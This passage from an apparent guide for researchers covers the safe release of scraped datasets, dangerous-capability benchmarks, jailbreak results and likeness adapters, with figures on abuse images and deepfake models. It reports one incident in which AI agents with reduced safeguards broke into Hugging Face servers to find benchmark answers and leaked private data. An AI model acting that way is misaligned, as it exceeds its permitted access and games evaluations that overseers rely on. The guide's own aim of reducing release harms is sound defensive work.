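The NudeNet dataset was far smaller, with just over 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography websites. Researchers used it to build tools that detect nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The charity did not search for abuse images that were new to it.

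Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, had offered the dataset since June 2019 and removed the images after a notice from the charity. By then more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked at 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Many of the researchers may therefore never have held the illegal files.

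Nearly 680 images in 700,000 is about one in a thousand, while LAION's 2,236 matches in 5.85 billion are about one in 2.6 million. The two searches used different methods, but that can hardly explain a 2,500-fold gap. The source of the images is a more plausible explanation. Anyone who collects nude pictures of strangers from the web, without verified ages, should expect some to show minors, even in a small dataset.

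An unchecked release can also harm people who download it in good faith. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that a mobile app developer uploaded NudeNet to Google Drive, and Google suspended his accounts over abuse images in the dataset. His report to a child safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

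### Links instead of files

CommonPool and LAION-5B were both published as tables of links and captions, and users download the images themselves. This spares the makers from distributing copies of other people's pictures, and it lets a person keep a photograph from later users of the dataset by deleting it from the website. Hong and colleagues found that 21.4% of the links in their sample failed in April 2025, although every image had downloaded in 2023. In about a fifth of the failures, the website refused access.

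Even when a dataset contains only links, however, anyone who downloads all the linked images gets the faces, the passports and any illegal images that are still online. In a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel concludes that anyone who had downloaded the LAION-5B images even in late 2023 possessed thousands of illegal ones. LAION stressed in its response that its datasets contained "no images", which was true, but those users still had the illegal images. Captions, including any names in them, also stay in the table after a picture is deleted, and copies of the picture often remain on other websites.

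Publishing links instead of images makes checking harder in some ways. Two people who download the same table a year apart get different datasets, so the makers can vouch only for what they saw. Somebody could also take over a dead address and put a different image there. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that cleaning up afterwards is also difficult because no central authority hosts the images. LAION computed its hashes in 2023 to guard against tampering, and the hashes later made it possible to clean the dataset too. Authors who release links would do well to publish a hash for each image.

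### What a clean sample proves

Authors who cannot inspect everything can inspect a random sample. Suppose they read n items and find nothing bad. If a share p of the whole dataset is bad, the chance of drawing n good items in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a random sample of n items contains no bad ones, then with 95% confidence the bad share of the dataset is no more than about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the bad share p. A clean sample of 10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which in a dataset of five billion items could still mean up to 1.5 million bad ones.

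| Random items read, none bad | Upper bound on bad share | Bad items possible in 1 million | Bad items possible in 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 15 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 150,000 |

The table's figure of 1.5 million is an upper bound on the number of bad items, not an estimate of how many there are. The bound assumes that readers recognise every bad item they see. If they notice only 80% of them, it rises to 3/(0.8n), which is 1.9 million items in the same example.

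Sampling works well only for common problems. A team would have needed a random sample of about 7.8 million to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 2,236 links that LAION removed, which would take more than five years of full-time work at five seconds per image. Matching against hash lists is the only practical way to find something so rare. With NudeNet, about 3,100 random images would have been enough, so a researcher who casually browsed the dataset was quite likely to come across an abuse image, which is a strong reason to run the matching first.

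A targeted search finds more bad items than random sampling for the same effort. Thiel began with the images most likely to be sexual, and Hong and colleagues began with documents containing relevant keywords. But finding nothing among the riskiest items gives little evidence about the rest, and counts from a targeted search cannot simply be scaled up to the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues could scale up their résumé count because they had run the keyword search on a random thousandth of CommonPool. Authors should ideally use both targeted search and random sampling, and report the two results separately.

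### The order of checks for a scraped release

The sequence matters, since the early checks can make later ones unnecessary or safer to carry out.

1. Establish where the data came from and on what terms. ICML's 2024 guidelines have a separate prompt for authors who scraped a particular source, such as Twitter. Pages behind a login are not public in any useful sense, and sources like amateur pornography are best left out unless the research truly depends on them. Under its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS expects authors who collect real people's data to ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. It also tells them not to reuse datasets that the original makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

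2. Match images and videos against known abuse material before anyone on the team browses them, and if possible during collection, so that the team never stores the files. Authors can use PhotoDNA or approach NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They should not try to confirm matches by looking. A dataset of weather records or product reviews can skip this step.

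3. Search for personal data and remove what the research does not need. Software can flag names, card numbers and faces, but authors should test it on a few thousand of their own items and publish its recall. Microsoft's Presidio, the tool that Hong and colleagues used, flagged 1.3 million possible names in the captions of their sample, and many of its detections were wrong. Authors should delete location tags and other camera information as well.

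4. Read a random sample, and search the riskiest parts separately. A useful report gives the number of items read, the number of problems found and the resulting upper bound, so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation.

5. Give people a way to report what the checks missed. The Canadian Centre recommends this for anyone who distributes datasets or models. An email address is enough for a small release, provided that somebody reads the messages. Opt-out forms are a weaker protection, because most people have no idea that they are in a dataset and so never ask to leave it.

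CommonPool's users can switch off its face blurring, and the published face coordinates would help someone collect faces. Models trained on blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. If the research doesn't need faces, authors who release image files should blur the faces permanently. Authors who release only links can't do that, but they can leave out links to images in which they detect a face.

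For most student projects, these checks are less work than they sound. Someone who scrapes 20,000 restaurant reviews can check the website's terms, remove the usernames, search for telephone numbers and read 1,000 of the reviews within a week. If none of those 1,000 has a problem, probably no more than about 60 of the 20,000 do, and few of those would cause serious harm.

### Curated and synthetic data

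A curated benchmark needs fewer checks than a scraped dataset. At two minutes per item, one person can read 1,000 questions in about 33 hours, and a second reader can catch what the first missed. Because they read every item, there is no sampling error, but both readers could still misjudge the same item. Authors still have to check where the items came from, because a curated set may also be scraped. For example, hand-picking photographs from the web doesn't mean that the people in them consented. For images of people, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues at Sony AI recommend settling purpose, consent and privacy before collection, instead of repairing the dataset afterwards.

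Synthetic data can still depict real people, because the models that generate it sometimes reproduce their training data. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted personal information from ChatGPT and near-copies of training images from image generators. Authors should therefore search synthetic text for real names and contact details, and match synthetic photographs against known illegal images. People can read only a sample of a million generated dialogues, so the rule of three applies to them as it does to scraped ones.

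Curating dangerous content does not make it safe, and can make it more dangerous. If a chemist writes 200 questions about making a poison gas and two colleagues correct the answers, the dataset will pass all the checks above, but the corrections will make it more useful to a poisoner than a scraped forum full of mistakes.

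## Benchmarks that test dangerous skills: what to publish and what to hold back

Few benchmarks contain material as dangerous as a chemist's questions about poison gas. Most test mathematics, programming, reading or general reasoning, and someone who wants to do harm learns nothing useful from them. For example, a file of 5,000 algebra problems with worked solutions teaches less than a school textbook. Authors can release such benchmarks in full, including the answers, and answer N/A to question 11.

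General benchmarks fall outside question 10 because the path from one to any particular crime is too indirect. Developers do use benchmarks to improve their models, and a model that gets better at programming will also program better for criminals, but programming textbooks also help criminals program better.

However, a benchmark's subject is only a rough guide to whether access should be gated. A first-year chemistry exam doesn't need gating, but a programming benchmark built from real software could reveal an unpatched security flaw.

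### Deciding part by part

A benchmark on a dangerous subject is usually a set of files with very different risks. It contains questions and often reference answers. If it tests AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, it also contains the programs the agents work on and the code that scores the agents. Running the benchmark produces the tested models' outputs, logs of every step the agents took, and a table of results.

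It is better to assess each part of a benchmark separately, considering the marginal risk of publishing it and what other researchers would lose without it. The questions may reveal only what the benchmark's makers worry about, while the answers may give a misuser the very information they lack. Logs can help a misuser even more, because they record which attempts failed as well as which one worked. Scores rarely help anyone do harm. Authors who judge only the benchmark as a whole may withhold harmless scoring code, or publish a working attack along with it.

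Most of those researchers want to run the benchmark on a new model and compare scores. They need the questions, the software environment and the scoring code, but seldom the outputs from other people's tests. In computer security, the outputs tend to be the most dangerous part, so withholding them hinders few of these researchers. Biology is harder because a detailed question can itself be sensitive.

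### Security flaws, old and new

The risk of publishing a software flaw depends mostly on whether people are still exposed to it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. All the flaws came from public records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, and developers had fixed each one at least three months before it entered the benchmark.

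A fix protects only the people who install it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers routinely study published fixes to work out how to attack systems that still lack them. But attackers can do this from the day the fix appears, so a benchmark released months later gives them little extra help. Three months is probably generous for a web browser that updates itself and rather short for factory equipment updated once a year. Authors who copy the rule should consider how quickly users of their software install fixes.

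Agents also found 34 flaws that nobody had reported before. Wang and colleagues told the developers about all of them and promised not to publish the inputs that trigger them until a fix was available or 90 days had passed. Ninety days is a standard deadline in computer security and gives developers a reason to hurry, but it also allows a team to publish the inputs for flaws that are still unfixed. Developers had fixed only 10 of the 34 by the time of the paper. A benchmark team has little reason to publish inputs for unfixed flaws, because the benchmark works well without the new flaws.

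Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *MOBILECYBENCH*, which runs agents against 13 open-source Android apps that people were using at the time, some with more than 10 million downloads. The benchmark scores agents with 495 probes, small programs that check whether an attack has broken a security rule. One probe checks whether a home-automation server's record of a phone's location has changed, because only the official app should be able to change it. Probes therefore specify forbidden outcomes without explaining how to cause them.

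While building and running the benchmark, the team discovered 23 unreported flaws and notified the developers of each app. When the paper appeared, the developers had confirmed 12 of the flaws and fixed 7 of those. The team published the software for running the tests, all 13 app environments and all 495 probes. It also published five flaws that were already public, each as a pair of app versions from before and after the fix. It withheld the agents' exploits (working attacks) and the run logs. It also withheld the remaining pairs, which it will add as fixes come out.

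Another group can use the public parts to test a new agent and count the probes it triggers. Until the remaining pairs are published, the group cannot inspect the original exploits or match all of its own exploits to particular flaws. This loss is modest and mostly temporary.

It is less clear how much misuse withholding the exploits prevents. The apps and several of the agents are public. With two attempts of two hours each, the best agent broke a security rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it could install its own app on the victim's phone, even without the original source code. A capable attacker could therefore rediscover many of the flaws. Withholding the exploits still denies a shortcut to people who have less skill or whose agent refuses to help, as one of the tested agents did in 42.4% of its runs. But only fixing the flaws gives lasting protection, so telling the developers about them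 matters more than withholding the logs.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, held back much more. They tested agents in five non-public software environments, some with flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet fixed. The paper refers to the environments by labels such as "ENV-A" and withholds the test inputs and detailed scoring rules. It reports that the agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three, but it does not name the software.

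Nobody outside the team can check those scores. That is an acceptable limitation in a study of how agents handle flaws whose solutions they cannot have seen in training, but it would defeat the purpose of a benchmark meant for others to run.

Private files can also leak. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, searched for the solutions to a benchmark. The agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Authors who hold back exploits or answers should keep them off any machine that an agent under test can reach.

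### "Similar benchmarks are already public"

Researchers who release security benchmarks often defend the release by pointing to earlier ones. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could break into 36 web applications. The researchers argue that similar frameworks had already been released, so theirs is a natural progression and not a new risk. They also say that the tests run in isolated environments and that defenders need to know what agents can do.

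Ren and colleagues could have made the stronger argument that withholding HackWorld's tasks would have protected nobody. All 36 come from three public collections of capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. Anyone could get the challenges, which came with solutions, from those collections.

The argument fails when the earlier benchmark is only similar. Two benchmarks can test the same skill with different flaws, and an unfixed flaw in a popular app is new information even if many other security benchmarks exist. Zhang and colleagues followed the example of two earlier teams and released MobileCyBench, but withheld the exploits. The precedent was a good reason to publish a benchmark for agents that carry out attacks, but it was irrelevant to flaws that nobody knew about when the earlier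 benchmarks came out.

An author who relies on this argument should be able to name the public source and show that it contains the same items at the same level of detail. The form of the earlier material also matters. If it is a few hundred forum posts of doubtful accuracy, a tested and corrected collection of them adds to what is already public. And if each new benchmark justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, the "boiling frog" problem returns.

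Low scores are an even weaker defence. In HackWorld's main tests, the best agent solved 11.1% of the tasks, and Ren and colleagues expected later agents to do much better. The best result in Wang and colleagues' 2025 CyberGym paper was 22.0%. A year later, one system that Heldt and colleagues tested successfully attacked 201 of 209 publicly known flaws. The tasks were different, so these figures do not measure progress exactly. But a benchmark stays public while agents improve, so authors should ask what a much better agent could do with it.

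### Requests, jailbreaks and answers

Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A list of such requests is usually safe to publish, even if it looks alarming. Reading the question "How do I forge a prescription?" does not teach anyone to forge one, and people with bad intentions already know what they want to ask. Publishing the models' answers is riskier, because a file of 300 answers that comply with the requests could amount to a small manual.

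There are exceptions on both sides. A request that names a real person can be defamatory, and one with several paragraphs of expert detail may teach as much as an answer. Refusals are harmless, and so are most vague or useless replies.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They need not contain any dangerous knowledge, but one good jailbreak can extract many different answers, sometimes from many different models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, set out a release policy for this kind of material. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its policy rejects complete openness as a default and bases each decision mainly on four properties of the weakness that a benchmark has exposed:

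- Severity is how much harm could follow if somebody exploited the weakness.
- Transferability is whether an attack on one model also works on others.
- Scalability is whether people could use the attack widely with little extra effort.
- Patchability is whether the developer can still fix the weakness after publication. All eight models in this benchmark are open-weight, so nobody can centrally fix the copies already in use.

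MLCommons published each model's overall grade and how much less safely the model behaved under attack. It combined the results for each type of harm and each category of attack across all the models, so readers cannot look up which model is weakest on which subject. It also published the scoring rubric and the measured error rates. The consortium withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates and code, and did not identify the specific attacks it used. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the complete records under controlled conditions. So far a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations, which is useful but not a substitute for review by outsiders.

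Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each type of content by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They asked, among other things, whether the content has any lawful purpose and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. The second question is especially useful because publishing information again changes little if attackers already have it but cannot obtain the materials.

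Judging a benchmark by the worst realistic case is more cautious than estimating expected harm. That caution is sensible for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but applying it to everything could lead authors to gate a benchmark on spam.

The policy sometimes favours publication. Child safety experts advised MLCommons that separate results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that fight it, and the consortium expects to publish them in future. It adopted a member organisation's suggestion that such sensitive results must come with margins of error. Version 1.0 could not meet this condition because its automatic scoring made too many mistakes and it had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm.

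For this reason, MLCommons withheld each model's detailed results for every type of harm, including defamation. Authors should therefore be careful about citing the policy as a precedent for hiding scores on safety grounds. MLCommons also keeps its prompts secret, partly to stop developers from training models to pass the test, but that reason applies equally to benchmarks of harmless skills such as spelling.

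A small team can use the same criteria without an auditing system. Suppose a doctoral student writes 400 harmful requests and tests ten models on them, using two jailbreaks from well-known papers. She can publish the requests and scores and cite the two papers, since withholding public jailbreaks would achieve little. She can describe the harmful answers in general terms, with a few redacted examples, and withhold the full text. If she had invented a new jailbreak that worked on all ten models, she would have a much better reason to tell the developers first and delay publishing its exact wording.

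### Biology questions

A difficult question about laboratory work may reveal which problem matters and what a solution would look like, even without the answer. Makers of biology benchmarks have dealt with this in several ways.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) was an early example in 2024. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and the makers removed sensitive material before releasing the rest openly. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that the biology questions have become a widely used stand-in for a model's capacity for malicious use, and that researchers also use them to test methods of removing knowledge from models.

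Open release made that wide use easy. But a proxy measures the danger only indirectly, and filtering out the most sensitive questions probably makes the measure even less direct.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, is closer to practical work. It tests whether models can help solve problems that arise in dual-use virology methods, and compares them with human experts. The questions are not openly downloadable, so people who want to test a model have to request access. The case for this restriction grows stronger the more closely a test resembles the help a misuser would need.

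Several of the same researchers later worked on BioTIER, which has 542 questions in three sets. Catastrophe Avoidance, with 249 questions, covers the narrow range of highest-risk topics. Another 149 questions concern biomedical research with notable potential for misuse. The remaining 144, called Related Biology, are harmless, although some were deliberately written to be close to the boundary.

Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse to answer the first set for everyone except specially vetted researchers who check whether the protections work. They recommend that models answer the second set for verified scientists under institutional oversight, and the third for anybody. Nobody has yet systematically deployed such verification for AI in biology, and a scientist's credentials do not prove good intentions.

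The makers of BioTIER handle access to the benchmark by request, for legitimate model evaluation, and offer the data behind the paper to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. The sets don't determine who may download the benchmark. The makers think models should answer the 144 harmless questions for the general public, so misuse can hardly be the reason for restricting them. Contamination is a better reason. Marshall and colleagues worry that developers could train on the questions, and have kept a separate set in reserve to detect it.

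BioTIER is also a rare case in which part of the *results* was sensitive. Most of the 52 tested models answered every question on one high-risk topic. Naming the topic would have shown misusers where safeguards were weakest, so the paper calls it only "CA-1". Readers still learn that most models share this gap, and the benchmark's makers could tell the model developers privately what the topic is.

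### Sorting model answers by severity

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) provides the most detailed plan for releasing harmful answers. The researchers sent 480 prompts about misuse of biomedical research to five AI systems and sorted the 2,400 responses into four levels. Level 0 is a refusal, level 1 contains only general concepts, level 2 gives some technical details, and level 3 is a complete procedure.

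The published percentages imply the following split:

| Level | Responses | Share | Release plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1,534 | 64% | Generally shareable after routine screening |
| 2 | 809 | 34% | May need redaction |
| 3 | 57 | 2% | No unrestricted release |

Only 57 of the 2,400 responses are too dangerous to publish in any recognisable form. Withholding all 2,400 would make it needlessly hard for others to study how models refuse.

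The routine screening matters because software assigned the levels. When its ratings were compared with human judgements on 250 responses, the software had identified 91.1% of those at level 2 or above, and 85.4% of the responses it rated that high belonged there. If these rates hold for the whole set, about 70 responses with technical details are among the 1,534 that look safe. A person should read all 1,534 before release, which would take a week or two because the responses are short.

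Zhu and colleagues plan to publish sanitised descriptions of the 24 scenarios behind the prompts, redacted templates, the scoring rubric, the analysis code and combined results. They will release the unredacted high-risk prompts and complete level 3 answers only through controlled access, if at all. Applicants must state their research purpose, intended use, institution and plan for handling the data. They must also agree not to share the material or use it to make models more capable, and they may receive only the part they need.

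These are sensible conditions, but the policy does not specify who decides on a request or how long a decision should take. The paper's ethics statement also requires users to accept terms before accessing "the data", while the appendix promises unrestricted release of the sanitised parts, so it is unclear which rule applies to which file. Authors can avoid this confusion by listing each file with its access condition.

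### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biological data raise a further problem, because a dataset can be dangerous even if no person could learn anything from reading it. It may instead allow a model to learn to predict or design something harmful. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. The levels depend on what an AI system could learn from the data:

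| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses likely to cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
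| 4 | What makes viruses with human pandemic potential worse than their known forms | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data, including heart scans, recordings of birdsong and photographs of diseased leaves, belong at level 0 and would need no restrictions under this scheme. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would also have to work on the data inside a secure environment instead of downloading them.

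The evidence comes from models whose developers left viral data out of training. ESM3, a protein model, was noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks about human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of the researchers behind the levels then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at one task concerning variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

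These results suggest that access to the right data affects what a model can do. They also show why leaving data out of an open-weight model may not be enough, since anyone who has the data can restore the ability. But the experiments mostly concern plain genetic and protein sequences, which belong at level 1. The case for the upper levels depends more on the assumption that data about what viruses *do* are especially useful for building dangerous models.

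Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and their examples preliminary, and they point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data, the levels will need revising. They recommend testing systematically how models change when developers add or remove particular datasets.

The researchers criticise existing US rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They want an expert board to turn the levels into objective rules, for example by naming the virus families and amounts of data that count. Until a board does this, two careful laboratories could put the same dataset at different levels.

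The proposal is not law, and its rules would cover only newly created data. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. For now, it mainly helps authors explain their decisions. A team with ordinary biological data can cite level 0 as a reason for open release. If the data might belong at level 3 or 4, the team should consult a biosecurity specialist before publishing anything.

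### Usual treatment of each part

The treatments below are starting points, and authors can depart from them if they explain why.

| Part released | Main risk | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in mathematics, coding or general reasoning | No meaningful misuse risk | Publish in full |
| Software environments and scoring code | Saves an attacker some setup time | Publish, after removing unfixed flaws that are not yet public |
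| Security flaws with a fix | Some users have not installed it | Publish after a delay that suits the software |
| Unfixed flaws, working exploits and agent logs | Attackers can use them immediately | Tell the developers and withhold until there is a fix |
| Short harmful requests | Little, unless they name people or contain expert detail | Publish, with redactions where needed |
| New jailbreaks | People can reuse them on many models | Describe the type, tell developers and withhold the exact wording |
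| Harmful model answers | Grows with the amount of usable detail | Publish scores and harmless answers, redact partial instructions and withhold complete ones |
| Expert questions on dangerous biology | The question itself may teach something | Filter before open release, or share on request |
| Biological data | A model may learn a dangerous ability | Publish most data openly and seek specialist advice on the few high-risk kinds of virus data |
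| Combined results | May point to a weakness that nobody has fixed | Publish, leaving out the name of the weakness if necessary |

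## Adapters and other small add-ons to open-weight models

Most adapters and other small components that researchers publish for open-weight models are as harmless as a benchmark of school arithmetic. But a few can cause serious harm, and their size does not indicate which ones.

### How an adapter works

A language model or image generator consists mostly of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x from the previous step into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

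W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter's rank r is 16. Then A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Researchers choose the constant α before training to scale the adapter's output. B normally starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter doesn't change the model.

A and B together contain

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

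new parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in W, or 0.78%. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter for 128 such matrices takes up about 34 megabytes. A base model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes.

With such a low rank, an adapter can change the output of each matrix in only 16 independent directions. That is too few to build an image generator from scratch, but it can be enough to add one artist's style or one person's face, because the base model can already draw faces in general.

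Users can load an adapter alongside the base model and switch it on and off, or they can calculate the combined weights W′ once and save them as an ordinary model. The merged model behaves the same way as the base model with its adapter, so authors should judge the two forms of release alike, even though the merged file is hundreds of times larger.

### Add-ons that score, sort or inspect

Some adapters act as reward scorers, which grade what a model writes without changing it. *KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that grades solutions to mathematics problems. The base model writes a solution with the adapter switched off. The adapter is then switched on for one extra step, in which the model reads a question mark and computes how likely a plus sign is to come next rather than a minus sign. This likelihood is the grade, which software uses to choose which of several partial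 solutions to continue.

Researchers also release classifiers, which sort text or images into categories such as spam and not spam. A probe is usually a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to determine one fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The robot study *Not All Features Are Created Equal* comes with more than 520 sparse autoencoders for reading the internal activity of five robot models.

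*Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines an adapter with new vocabulary symbols. Each symbol stands for a stretch of text that an AI agent writes repeatedly, such as the standard wording for calling a search tool. With one base model, the agent's output on a trivia test was 27% shorter.

A scorer or classifier produces no harmful text or pictures itself, but people can still misuse it. For example, a fraudster could have a chatbot write 100 scam messages, use a scorer trained to rate how convincing they are, and send only the best one. Authors therefore have to consider what people could do with the base model, the add-on and ordinary software together.

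### "It is not a pre-trained model"

Some authors answer the safeguards item by citing the type of component they release. *Subject or Style* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) describes a way to combine two image adapters, one trained on a subject and one on an artistic style. It answers N/A, saying that the method uses LoRA and "is not a pre-trained model, so there is no such risk". Huang and colleagues give a similar reason, that theirs is a "parameter-efficient adaptation method" for base models that are already public. They trained only 0.1% of the parameters.

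An adapter is indeed not a pre-trained model, but question 11 covers it all the same if the misuse risk is high.

Size is an even weaker argument. Kuang and colleagues' mathematics scorer has a rank of 256 and Zhang and Xiong's image adapters have a rank of 8, so the scorer has 32 times as many parameters for a matrix of the same size. Yet a rank-8 adapter trained on photographs of a classmate could do far more harm than any mathematics scorer.

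Both N/A answers may still be correct, but for reasons that are better than the ones given and that a reviewer can check. Zhang and Xiong tested their method on subjects such as a bowl of berries, a clock and a toy. Somebody could apply their code to an adapter of a real person, but existing methods can already combine adapters, and theirs mainly improves the balance between subject and style. Huang and colleagues trained their adapter to reproduce the base model's own predictions from shorter input, so the training added no dangerous knowledge.

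### Likeness adapters

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the clearest evidence against the argument from size. The researchers counted add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular person's appearance, using Civitai, a website where people share and tag image models. An initial check showed that almost all models tagged "Celebrity" were meant for making realistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers collected every model with that tag.

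The study found 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, but one user had shared 975.

The researchers then took a separate sample of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generators, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They excluded models that few people had downloaded and labelled the rest by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were likeness models, and 96% of those depicted women. The share was similar among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 of which depicted women.

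Making a likeness adapter takes little effort. Some of the most popular adapters used about 200 pictures, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. According to one online tutorial, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen video gamer might own, can produce results in 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from uploaders and tutorials and did not train an adapter themselves.

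The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so the study can't show how many downloads led to sexual pictures. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". But Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. The count also depends on uploaders' tags, and it misses every adapter that people made at home or shared privately.

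Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. In December, 44.3% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were likeness adapters. A better base model made the same small add-on more useful, as one would expect if the base model supplies the realism and the adapter supplies the person. An adapter can therefore be harmful because it needs to add so little to the base model.

### What the hosting sites now allow

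When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Civitai accepted likeness models as long as the pictures advertising them were not suggestive. In May 2025 the site banned all models designed to depict real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. Civitai cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, studied how people use adapters on Civitai. They say adapters open up new creative opportunities but also make abuse easier. Their data also helped show what happened after the ban. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, but according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July 2025. The copies had names like "Test model",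 so that searching for the person depicted wouldn't find them. About a tenth of the deleted adapters were publicly available again within months, and others may remain on private computers.

The deepfake trade on Civitai depended heavily on adapters. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* describes research, completed before the ban, in which 86% of users' deepfake requests involved LoRAs. Old requests and responses were still visible on the site in early 2026.

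Hugging Face's position is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which most likeness adapters would break. However, 404 Media found that the policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban likeness models. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* had presented consent as a central principle, covering both what users see and how people's identities are represented.

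Enforcement has been patchy under either reading. After a journalist sent Hugging Face links to likeness models of teenage celebrities, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. By August 2026 the policy also required uploaders to take appropriate steps, before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. This duty applies to anyone who uploads an image adapter there, whatever a conference checklist requires.

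### Compare the model before and after

A sound argument about an add-on starts from what it makes newly possible. Authors can run the base model and the derived model on the same tasks, with the same instructions and settings, and calculate

change = score of derived model − score of base model

For tasks that resemble a step in some misuse, this change is a first indication of the marginal risk. A change near zero on every relevant task is much better evidence for an N/A answer than a parameter count.

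Evaluators should test the base model with the best methods an ordinary person could use, or the comparison will exaggerate what the add-on contributes. In Huang and colleagues' study, one base model scored 34.4% on a programming test with plain instructions and 54.3% with their adapter, an apparent gain of 20 points. But the base model alone reached 53.6% with ReAct, a published way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Anyone can use ReAct, so the adapter added less than one point to what people could already achieve. The adapter can also make an agent cheaper to run, which would help criminals slightly, as a faster computer would.

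Kuang and colleagues' scorer and a likeness adapter are technically similar, but they come out very differently:

| | Mathematics reward scorer | Likeness adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public mathematics problems | Perhaps 20 photographs of one person |
| What the base model does alone | Writes solutions | Draws people in general |
| What the add-on contributes | Picks out the better solutions | Makes the pictures look like that person |
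| Likely misuser | Hard to name one | A harasser without technical skill |
| Sensible release | Open | None without the person's consent |

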